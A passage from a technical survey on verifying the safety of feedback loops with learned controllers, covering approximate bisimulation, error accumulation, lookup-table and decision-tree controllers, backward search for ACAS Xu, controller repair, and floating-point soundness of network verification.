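Ignoring time helps on the clock problems. Dividing each second into more steps makes runs longer and adds states, but it does not change the order of events, so the learned quotient stays small. For the termination problems, the quotient also gives the exact inputs for which each program stops, whereas the other tools only decide whether it stops for all inputs. But nuXmv took a fraction of this method's time on the robot problems, where two of the three requirements are plain safety.

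The benchmarks in both papers are protocols, programs and robots on a grid, and none contains a neural controller. Every state is a list of whole numbers.

### Why linear ranking functions fail on the one-neuron loop

On whole-number states, a linear function with whole-number coefficients falls by at least 1 whenever it falls at all. The decrease can be arbitrarily small when states are real-valued. One example is h(x) = a − bx, with b positive, on the middle class of the one-neuron loop. When x doubles, h falls by bx, which is b/2 at x = 0.5 but only b/1000 at x = 0.001, and approaches zero as x does.

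Rounding h to whole numbers does not help. On this class h lies between a − b and a, so it can fall by a full unit at most b times, while the state 2⁻ⁿ needs n steps to enter U. For the same reason, no function that is bounded on the class works, and this includes every ReLU or tanh network. The function −log₂ x works, since it falls by exactly 1 with each doubling and grows without limit near 0. But a program that tries only linear functions will never find it. It will keep splitting the class, and the piece next to 0 will always have the same problem.

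A safety proof for this loop needs no ranking function. If X₀ contains no positive states, the invariant {x ≤ 0} proves safety, and if it contains a positive state, a simulation from that state finds the violation. The ranking function would add only a proof that every state in the middle class becomes unsafe. An engineer may want that proof to map the exact limits of a controller, but doesn't need it to certify one initial set.

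Better ranking functions don't help when a system has no finite stutter-insensitive quotient. Abate and colleagues give the example of a counter that decreases to zero, with "even", "odd" and "zero" as observables. A higher starting number produces more alternations between even and odd, so no two numbers are equivalent, and bisimulation learning runs forever.

### Allowing a small distance

Another way to loosen bisimilarity is to let matching states differ slightly. *Controller Synthesis for Safety and Reachability via Approximate Bisimulation* (Girard, 2010) describes the class of continuous and hybrid systems with exactly bisimilar finite models as quite restricted. *Approximation Metrics for Discrete and Continuous Systems* (Girard and Pappas, 2007) had already argued that exact relations are unsuitable for models of the physical world, because the slightest error destroys them, and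 proposed measuring the distance between two systems' behavior. Under the approximate bisimulations in Girard and Pappas's *Approximate Bisimulations for Constrained Linear Systems*, the distance between observations "is and remains" small.

For loops without disturbances, Coppola, Schnitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Existence and Synthesis of Multi-Resolution Approximate Bisimulations for Continuous-State Dynamical Systems*, give a simple definition. An *ε-approximate bisimulation* is a relation between the states of the loop and those of an abstraction such that

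- every initial state of either system is related to an initial state of the other,
- if two states are related, so are their next states, and
- related states are at most ε apart.

With ε = 0, the two systems follow identical runs. When ε is positive, the relation no longer divides states into classes. If a is within ε of b and b is within ε of c, a and c can be 2ε apart, so a state of the loop may be related to several abstract states.

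The safety argument follows from the third condition. As *Approximate Bisimulation and Discretization of Hybrid CSP* (2016) points out, every reachable state of one system lies close to a reachable state of the other. So if the abstraction never comes within ε of U, the loop never enters U. If the abstraction reaches a point where everything within ε is unsafe, the loop is unsafe. If it only comes near the edge of U, the result is inconclusive, and one has to try a smaller ε.

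### How the error accumulates

The obvious way to build such an abstraction is to lay a grid over the state space and round the next state to the nearest grid point at every step. Suppose each rounding moves the state by at most 0.01. If the loop multiplies distances by at most L per step, the distance d between the loop and its abstraction satisfies

next d ≤ L · d + 0.01.

The table shows the largest possible distance after several steps if both start at the same point.

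| Steps | L = 1/2 | L = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.015 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.0194 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.01998 | 10.23 |

If the loop halves distances, the error never exceeds 0.02, because half of 0.02 plus a new rounding error of 0.01 is 0.02. The relation "at most 0.02 apart" is therefore an approximate bisimulation, and the abstraction is valid for runs of any length. In general, if the loop multiplies distances by at most L, and L is less than 1, the error stays below 0.01/(1 − L). If the loop doubles distances, early rounding errors grow exponentially, and the abstraction soon gives no useful information about the loop.

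The one-neuron loop does both, since it halves negative states and doubles positive ones. For X₀ = [−1, −0.5], a grid from −1 to 0 with a spacing of 0.02 has 51 points. The abstraction on this grid never rises above 0, so it never reaches the enlarged unsafe set {x ≥ 0.98}. Because it also stays within 0.02 of the loop, this finite abstraction proves the loop safe, even though the bounded-reach quotient is infinite.

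The method fails if the states just above 0 are included. Suppose a deterministic abstraction with m states could track the loop there with an error ε below 1/2. If the loop starts at 2⁻ⁿ, where n is much larger than m, it stays close to 0 for more than m steps, so the abstraction must stay within about ε of 0 during those steps. But the abstraction must visit some state twice within m steps, and from then on it repeats the same cycle forever. It is therefore still within about ε of 0 when the loop reaches 1, which puts them more than ε apart. So the borderline at 0, which makes the bounded-reach quotient infinite, also rules out a finite approximate bisimulation.

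Brief expansion alone does not have this effect. Coppola and colleagues study the loop x′ = 2x on the states from 1 to 16, where every run leaves the interval within five steps. This loop has an approximate bisimulation with ε = 1 and 16 abstract states, the smallest number possible. No approximate bisimulation exists for any ε if the states start at 1 and have no upper limit.

### Varying the error across the state space

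Coppola and colleagues also let the permitted error depend on the state, so the abstraction can be fine where precision matters and coarse elsewhere. For x′ = 2x on [1, 16], they allow an error that rises from 0.5 at x = 1 to 3 at x = 13. Eight abstract states are then enough, whereas a uniform error of 0.5 would require 32.

A finite abstraction provably exists for any permitted error if two conditions hold on a bounded region. Runs that start close together must stay close, within a bound that does not depend on the number of steps, and all runs must converge to a stable rest point. The second condition can be replaced by requiring every run to leave the region within a fixed number of steps. Both versions cover some loops that temporarily push runs apart.

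Their program follows the same pattern as bisimulation learning. It groups sampled transitions into cells, uses a solver to find how far the relation has to extend around each cell, and searches for counterexamples. If a cell cannot stay within the permitted error, the program splits that cell and all the cells that lead to it, because the error may have built up earlier in the run.

On a two-variable system for which earlier work had used a uniform grid of 400 states, the program needed 171 states and about 17 seconds, and its worst error was 20% below the permitted limit. For another system, in which neighbouring runs can move apart at first, it found a valid abstraction with 400 states in 118 seconds. On a linear system, however, reducing the permitted error from 0.2 to 0.1 increased the number of states from 203 to 1,431 and the time from 9 to 93 seconds.

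All of these systems have two variables, and none has a neural controller. Most of the running time goes into the solver's search for counterexamples, which Coppola and colleagues say scales poorly with the number of variables. For nonlinear systems, they expect the solver to handle low-degree polynomials in fewer than about six to eight variables. A large ReLU network would add a case distinction for every neuron that can switch on or off.

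### Do learned loops contract?

A loop *contracts* if it brings any two runs closer together. When the one-neuron loop has weight w = 0.4, each step multiplies distances by at most 0.9, so a rounding error of 0.01 per step adds up to at most 0.1. If w is above 1/2, the loop does not contract.

The error can stay bounded even when the loop is not a contraction. The loop with three neurons has pieces with slopes 5 and −5, so it can move two neighbouring states farther apart. But after one step every state is at least 0.7, where the network's output no longer depends on the state. If the initial state and every later state are rounded by at most 0.01, the error is at most 0.06 after the first step and 0.01 from then on.

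A controller trained to reach a target does not necessarily make neighbouring runs converge everywhere. A contracting region cannot contain the borderline between runs that recover and runs that fail, because runs on either side would have to converge. A verifier therefore has to find a region that excludes the borderline and that no run leaves. If this region contains no unsafe states, it is already an inductive invariant, and no abstraction is needed. The abstraction is useful when the region contains unsafe states that runs may pass through before coming to rest, as when a pendulum swings past its target into a forbidden angle. It can then show which initial states lead to runs that avoid the unsafe states.

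To certify contraction, one usually looks for a function V of two states that is at least as large as their distance and never increases when both states take a step. Girard and Pappas call this a *bisimulation function*. It resembles the Lyapunov functions that control engineers use to prove stability. A common candidate is

V(x, y) = √((x − y)ᵀ P (x − y)),

where P is a matrix that determines how much each direction counts. For a ReLU controller and a linear plant, the loop multiplies the difference between two states on the same polyhedron by a fixed matrix. If every one of these matrices shrinks V by at least the same factor, the whole loop contracts on any convex region it does not leave. A straight line between two states crosses finitely many polyhedra, and the loop shrinks each part of it.

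A network with 100,000 pieces requires 100,000 of these checks, all with the same P. Bounding the network and plant separately takes less computation, but the resulting bound may be too weak. For the loop x′ = x + u with u = −x/2 from the previous section, it gives a factor of 1 + 1/2 = 1.5 instead of the true 0.5. Coppola and colleagues note that finding such a function V is difficult in general, and their method avoids it by searching for the relation directly.

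### Bisimulation metrics in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, researchers use bisimulation to simplify what an agent observes, for example by discarding the background of a camera image. The agent acts in a Markov decision process, where each action gives a reward and leads to the next state with certain probabilities. According to *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026), two states of such a process are bisimilar if every action gives the same reward in both and has the same probability of leading to each class of bisimilar states. *Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models* (2026) calls this one of the strictest forms of abstraction that preserve the best achievable total reward.

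Exact agreement is rare, so researchers use a *bisimulation metric*, which measures how far two states are from being bisimilar. For a fixed controller without randomness, one can define it by

d(x, y) = |r(x) − r(y)| + γ · d(f(x), f(y)),

where r is the reward and γ is a discount factor below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The distance d(x, y) is an upper bound on the difference between the total discounted rewards from x and y.

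That bound gives little information about safety in the distant future. Suppose the reward is −1 at every step in U and 0 elsewhere, with γ = 0.9. In the one-neuron loop, the state 2⁻¹⁰⁰ enters U after 100 steps and stays there, while 0 never enters it. The distance between them is 0.9¹⁰⁰/(1 − 0.9), or about 0.0003, compared with 10 between 0 and a state already in U. A distance below γᵏ guarantees only that two runs are both in U or both outside it at each of the first k steps.

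In practice, the metric is also only an approximation. *The Myhill-Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction* (2026) describes the usual approach, which trains a network to compress observations by minimising a loss based on bisimulation. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) instead trains the compressed state to predict the current reward and the next compressed state. Both kinds of training measure performance on samples. An average error of 0.001 over a million samples can include an error of 1 on a thousand of them, and it doesn't limit the error on unsampled states.

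A learned model can support a proof if a separate check covers every state. Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2022), in *Neural Abstractions*, train a ReLU network N to imitate the equations of motion f of a nonlinear system. The training loss adds up the errors on samples, but they do not rely on it. A solver searches the whole region for a state x where

‖f(x) − N(x)‖ > ε.

If it finds one, they add that state and other nearby states to the samples and continue training. If there is none, every run of the original system is also a run of the network model with a disturbance of up to ε, so a safety proof for the model carries over. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) presents this as one of two ways to account for the error. The other is to tighten the requirement, as when we enlarge U by ε.

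A solver needs a formula for the system. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) surveys what can be established from samples alone, when there is no formula. Independent random samples can bound the probability of a violation with a stated confidence, but they cannot rule one out. A guarantee for every state requires additional knowledge, such as a limit K on how quickly the error can change from one state to another. If every state is within δ of a sample, the error anywhere is at most the largest sampled error plus Kδ. But the number of samples needed to cover the space this way grows exponentially with the number of variables.

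## Does a controller with finitely many cells restore the guarantee?

Much of the difficulty in the earlier sections comes from having to bound the network's output over whole sets of states, where every neuron that could be on or off adds error. A controller avoids this if it divides the state space into finitely many *cells* and gives one fixed command in each. The verifier then only has to look up each cell's command.

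A decision tree is a simple controller of this kind. It applies a series of tests such as "is the speed at most 3?", and each series of answers leads to a command, so every cell is a box. Engineers often train a tree to imitate a network. Schilling, Lukina and colleagues did this for a quadrotor with six state variables (*Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time*). To verify the original network, Ivanov and colleagues had split the initial set into 16 parts and spent between 10 and 59 minutes on each. Verifying the 177-node tree took under seven minutes, without splitting the initial set.

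A disadvantage of cells is that neighbouring states can receive very different commands, so the verifier has to split any set of states that crosses a cell boundary. Schilling and colleagues point out that a tree with ℓ leaves can turn one set into ℓᵏ sets after k steps.

### The plant is still continuous

Let the plant be x' = 2x + u, with unsafe set U = {x ≥ 1}, and let the controller have a single cell with command 0. The loop is then x' = 2x, so positive states double at every step, as in the one-neuron loop with w = 3/2. Reach therefore never stops, and all five quotients are infinite.

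The same thing happens in less artificial plants. Suppose one car follows another, and in some cell the controller commands the following car to keep its current speed. If that cell contains arbitrarily small closing speeds, the entry times have no common bound. From a gap of 10 metres, the cars collide after 10 seconds at a closing speed of 1 metre per second, after 100 seconds at 0.1, and after 1,000 seconds at 0.01.

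Even the plant x' = x + u, which just adds the command to the state, can make safety undecidable. Schilling and colleagues prove this by encoding Turing machines, and also show that the problem is PSPACE-complete if the number of steps is limited. The two-counter machines from earlier sections give a short argument for the sampled case. Let the state be (p, a, b), where p is the program line and a and b are the counters. The controller needs one cell for each combination of the line, whether a is above 1/2, and whether b is above 1/2, so a program with k lines needs 4k cells. The controller does no arithmetic. Its command in each cell is the change that the instruction makes to the state. For example, "subtract 1 from a" becomes (1, −1, 0) if a is above 1/2 and (1, 0, 0) otherwise.

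The counters in this argument can grow without limit. For the plant x' = x + u, finitely many cells do guarantee a finite quotient if the state instead stays in a bounded region, the cells and observables are unions of boxes, and all commands are whole multiples of some unit. If that unit is rescaled to 1, a step can change the integer part of a variable but never its fractional part. The cells and observables are defined by comparing variables with finitely many constants, so the only other information that matters is where each fractional part lies among those of the constants. Because the region is bounded, this leaves finitely many classes, even under bisimilarity.

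The wheel from earlier sections shows why the common unit matters. It is a two-cell controller for this plant. It adds √2 − 1 (about 0.414) if x is below 2 − √2 (about 0.586) and otherwise subtracts 2 − √2. The two step sizes have no common unit, and bisimilarity merges no two positions. Digital controllers do have a common unit, but few physical plants only add the command to the state. A car's position, for example, also changes with its speed.

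### Rounding the plant as well

If we replace the plant with one that moves on a finite grid of n states, each of the five quotients has at most n classes, and Reach must stop because it runs out of new states. But six variables with 1,000 levels each give 10¹⁸ states. A program that handled a billion states per second would need about 32 years to visit them all.

The verdict also applies only to the grid. If we round the loop x' = 2x to multiples of 0.01, the state 0.003 becomes 0 and stays there, so the grid model is safe, but the real loop enters U at the ninth step.

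To cover the gap, each grid cell must lead to every cell that the real plant can reach from it. This makes the abstraction one-sided, so it can raise false alarms. In the example, the cell around 0 leads to its right-hand neighbour and from there eventually to U, even when the real loop starts at exactly 0 and never moves.

### Searching backwards from collisions

In their study of ACAS Xu, Bak and Tran round only the state that the networks receive. The aircraft still move continuously, so the rounded system is a cell-based controller with a continuous plant. For any such controller, the predecessor operation has a simple form:

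Pre(σ) = ⋃ᵤ (Cᵤ ∩ { x : P(x, u) ∈ σ }).

Here Cᵤ is the union of the cells with command u. The network's weights do not appear in the formula, because the verifier computes Cᵤ by running the network on one state per cell.

ACAS Xu has 45 networks, each with six layers of 50 neurons. The previous command and the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude determine which network runs. The five commands are straight flight and a weak or strong turn to either side. Once the command is fixed, the motion over one second is linear in the aircraft's positions and velocities. The search can therefore move a polytope of states back by one second with a single matrix multiplication. It works as follows:

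1. Divide the collision states, in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart at the same altitude, into small pieces. Combine each piece with each of the five commands that could have led to it.
2. Move the piece back by one second under its command.
3. Find all the cells that the result touches, and run the networks on each. Keep the cells in which a network gives the required command.
4. Repeat from the parts of the result that lie in those cells. Stop if none are left, or if the search reaches a distance of more than 60,760 feet, where encounters begin.

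The first attempt used cells of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, which gave 1,267,200 pieces, and it found real collisions within a minute. Many of these involved a fast intruder and a slow aircraft, so Bak and Tran restricted the aircraft's own speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second and used smaller cells. None of the resulting 3.7 million pieces led back to the start of an encounter, which proves that the rounded system is safe in this speed range. The proof took about 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors.

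Another collision, with a slower intruder, took 159 seconds to develop. A few seconds before it, the command changed from a weak left turn to a strong right turn as the intruder's relative angle passed from −180 to 180 degrees. These angles represent the same direction but are very different inputs to the network. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause of the collision.

For one pair of fixed speeds, the backward search finished in 61 seconds. An earlier forward analysis of a similar but simpler system, with smaller networks, needed 227 processor hours and 74 million pieces for the same speeds. However, the forward method can account for sensor errors and pilot delay, which the backward search leaves out.

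Finitely many cells do not guarantee that this search ends. Unlike Reach, it does not compare new sets with earlier ones, so it stops only if every backward path runs out of predecessors or reaches the start of an encounter. Bak and Tran note that an endless backward path could exist in theory, but they did not observe one.

They also prove that repeatedly halving the cells eventually gives either a safety proof for the rounded system or a collision in the original one. The collision is real, because the program replays it on the original system, but a proof for the rounded system does not cover the original networks. An engineer could make the proof apply to the aircraft's controller by installing the rounding in front of the networks. The controller would then behave like a large lookup table, although the aircraft would still store only the networks.

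### Controllers built from lookup tables

Cells can also be part of the controller's design from the start. Kresse and Lampert (2025), in *Differentiable Weightless Controllers*, replace the multiplications in a network with lookup tables. Their controller computes a command in three stages:

1. It compares each input with a list of thresholds and records a 1 for every threshold the input reaches. With thresholds at 10, 20 and 30, a reading of 25 becomes 1, 1, 0.
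2. It passes these bits through layers of small tables. Each table reads six bits and stores one output bit for each of their 64 combinations.
3. It counts the ones in the last layer and looks up the command for that count.

The thresholds divide the state space into boxes, and the count can take only finitely many values, so this is a cell-based controller. Training uses approximate gradients to choose the table entries and the connections between tables.

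Kresse and Lampert tested the finite design on five simulated robots. On four of them it scored about as well as ordinary networks, including a humanoid on which its median score was 6,100 against their 6,200. On the fifth, a running robot called HalfCheetah, it scored 7,500 against 11,500.

### Forward proofs with boxes

Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, verify such controllers and repair those that fail. One of the co-authors is Thomas Henzinger, who also co-authored the classification into STS1 to STS5. Their program, ReachECO, represents the reachable states by boxes, each inside a single cell. At every step it

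- looks up the cell's command,
- encloses all possible next states in a new box,
- encloses all states that the plant passes through on the way and checks them against U, and
- cuts the new box along the cell boundaries and merges boxes that fall into the same cell.

Merging normally leaves at most one box per cell, so the number of sets does not grow to ℓᵏ, but the merged boxes can include states that no run reaches. Checking the states between two control instants also catches brief visits to U.

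If all the new boxes lie inside the previous step's boxes, the program has found a forward fixed point, and the proof covers unlimited time. Having finitely many cells does not guarantee that this happens either, because the corners of the boxes have real coordinates and can keep moving, as the intervals did in the one-neuron loop that started in [−1, −0.5].

A proof that stops before reaching a fixed point doesn't rule out later failures, as decision trees for balancing a pole on a cart show. According to *VESPA* (2026), Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama had proved such trees correct for the first 10 steps. *VESPA* confirms that result but reports concrete unsafe states at later steps. For a different tree with five nodes, Schilling and colleagues found a fixed point, which proves that the tree keeps the pole balanced forever from the initial states they considered.

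### Repairing the cells that fail

When a box reaches U, the wrong command may have come several steps earlier, for example if a car is already going too fast to stop. ReachECO first looks for a different command in the box that failed. If no command works, it goes back to the preceding box and looks for a command after which every possible next box has a safe command. It repeats this from earlier boxes, looking one step further ahead each time. This is a game of a few moves between commands and disturbances, where the disturbance is which of the possible next boxes follows a command.

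Two repairs may require different commands in the same cell, so a constraint solver chooses one command per cell that satisfies all the repairs, favoring commands close to the original controller's. ReachECO then resumes verification from the earliest step that the changes could affect.

In the cruise-control experiment, the state consists of the gap p to the car ahead and its rate of change v. The command sets the relative acceleration, up to 100 metres per second squared in either direction. This is about ten times gravity, so the result says little about real cars. Some states are already doomed, meaning that no available command can prevent a collision. When the cars are approaching each other, these are the states with

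p ≤ v²/200.

At a closing speed of 40 metres per second, for example, the car needs a gap of more than 8 metres.

Kresse and colleagues trained five controllers, which crashed in 12% to 33% of sampled runs. The initial set for the proof covered about 96% of the states in which the cars were approaching each other, the gap was below a given limit, and a collision was still avoidable. After repair, all five controllers reached a fixed point within 200 steps, so they are safe for unlimited time. Their average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861.

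The time for verification and repair depended mainly on what information the program had about the doomed states. The table shows averages over the five controllers.

| Knowledge of doomed states | Gaps up to 30 m | Gaps up to 100 m |
|---|---|---|
| Only the collisions themselves | 163 s | – |
| Learned during repair | 29 s | – |
| Partial set computed in advance | 11 s | – |
| Learned during repair, with full braking as the only alternative | 5 s | 19 s |
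| Known exactly | 3 s | 2 s |

Without the exact set, ReachECO has to search many steps ahead to determine whether a state is doomed, and at least 11 steps for gaps up to 100 metres. With 11 possible commands per step, that makes almost 300 billion sequences, so the search was feasible only when full braking was the only alternative. If an engineer can work out the doomed states by hand, as here, the program can skip most of this computation.

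The repairs changed few cells. With 81 thresholds for each variable, the controller has 82 × 82 = 6,724 cells. ReachECO changed about 91 of them when the doomed states were known and about 153 when it had to learn them. Retraining the same controllers on the failures a verifier found also led to a proof, but changed the command in 97% of the states.

In a second experiment, Car2D, a car must steer around two obstacles. The original controller had no violation in 1,000 sampled runs, but verification failed at the third step. ReachECO then changed 39 of the 40,000 cells in 42 seconds, and the new controller passed verification. It is unclear whether the original was unsafe. Sampling may have missed a rare violation, since one that occurs in 0.3% of runs has about a 5% chance of never appearing in 1,000 samples. Verification may also have failed because the boxes included states the car cannot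 reach. Kresse and colleagues leave both explanations open.

Their third experiment uses the docking spacecraft, a benchmark that no tool in the ARCH-COMP competition has solved. They trained three lookup-table controllers for it and certified all three from a larger set of initial states than the competition uses. The proofs cover more than 850 steps, until the spacecraft docks, and took between 15 and 65 minutes including repair. Of about 689 million cells, ReachECO changed five in one controller, none in another and 3,309 in the third.

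### Which guarantees depend on the boxes?

If ReachECO certifies a controller, the safety guarantee holds for the exact equations of the plant, because the boxes contain every state that a real run can visit. The certificate covers unlimited time only if the program found a fixed point; otherwise it covers a fixed number of steps. A failed verification may be due to boxes that are too large.

If a controller has finitely many cells and commands, the repair search must end, because there are only finitely many possible controllers and each new repair constraint rules out the current one. Kresse and colleagues use this to prove termination for any fixed limit on the number of steps.

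They also prove that the search finds a repair if some assignment of commands to the given cells passes the box analysis, the search tries the commands in that assignment, and the solver does not run out of time. If the program returns "unknown", a safe controller may still exist, but a proof might need tighter boxes, smaller cells or a command that the search did not try.

### From real numbers to running code

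Most proofs about neural networks treat them as functions on the real numbers, but deployed code uses floating-point numbers, which have limited digits, and rounds after every operation. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give an example: 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. The order of operations also matters, since 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 is 1 in both.

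Rounding can invalidate a safety proof. The ReLU network described earlier stores a counter value n as y = 2⁻ⁿ. To change the counter, it computes ReLU(y + s − 1), where s is 1 if the instruction is active. If 32-bit code adds y and s first, the sum 1 + 2⁻²⁴ rounds to 1 when the counter reaches 24. The ReLU then returns 0 instead of y, and the counter can no longer change in either direction. A program could add 1 thirty times, subtract 1 thirty times, and go to an unsafe line only if the counter is not zero. With this program, the loop is safe over the real numbers but enters U when run with this code. If the code computes s − 1 first, or uses 64-bit numbers, the loop is safe.

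Szász and colleagues hid a similar mechanism in an image classifier, whose accuracy was 98.11% at one precision and 0.11% at the other. All eight verifiers they tested missed this flaw. The usual method of propagating bounds does cover the deployed network if it follows the code's exact order of operations, precision and rounding. But on parallel hardware, the order may differ between runs.

Ordinary training seems to cause much smaller errors. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) examines a program that certifies that small changes to an image cannot change a network's answer. For three normally trained networks, Murray found false certificates only for changes between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, whereas the usual limits are between 0.141 and 0.3. Murray then modified one network by adding large constants that cancel out almost exactly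 over the real numbers. The network's accuracy hardly changed, but at least 24 of its 9,549 certificates at the usual limit were false.

To rule out such errors, Murray keeps the analysis over the real numbers and adds a separate bound on the rounding. This method rejected every certificate known to be false, and on most networks it rejected few of the others. It does not yet cover tanh or sigmoid units, because their code introduces its own rounding errors.

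A feedback loop can amplify these small errors, just as it can the rounding errors of a grid. An error of 10⁻⁷ that doubles at every step exceeds 1 after 24 steps. A closed-loop proof can account for these errors by treating the rounding bound as a disturbance to the command, and it succeeds if the loop's safety margin is large enough.

Verifying the code directly would avoid the separate bound, but current tools cannot do this reliably. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) tested eight software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural-network code in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*. On average, the tools returned a correct verdict on 11%, an incorrect one on 3%, and none on the rest. One problem concerns the function x/(|x| + 1), which never decreases over the real numbers but in 32-bit arithmetic falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to 0.93749994 at about x = 15.000003.

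Finitely many cells make this problem much easier. If the deployed code receives only the cell and not the exact state, a verifier can run that code once for every cell and record the command. For the grid in Car2D, this takes 40,000 runs. In the lookup-table controllers, the order of addition also cannot change the result, because their circuits only compare, look up and add whole numbers. The sensors still round, so a state close to a threshold may be placed in the neighbouring cell. Near thresholds, the proof must allow for the commands of both cells or use the boundaries that the sensor's rounding produces.
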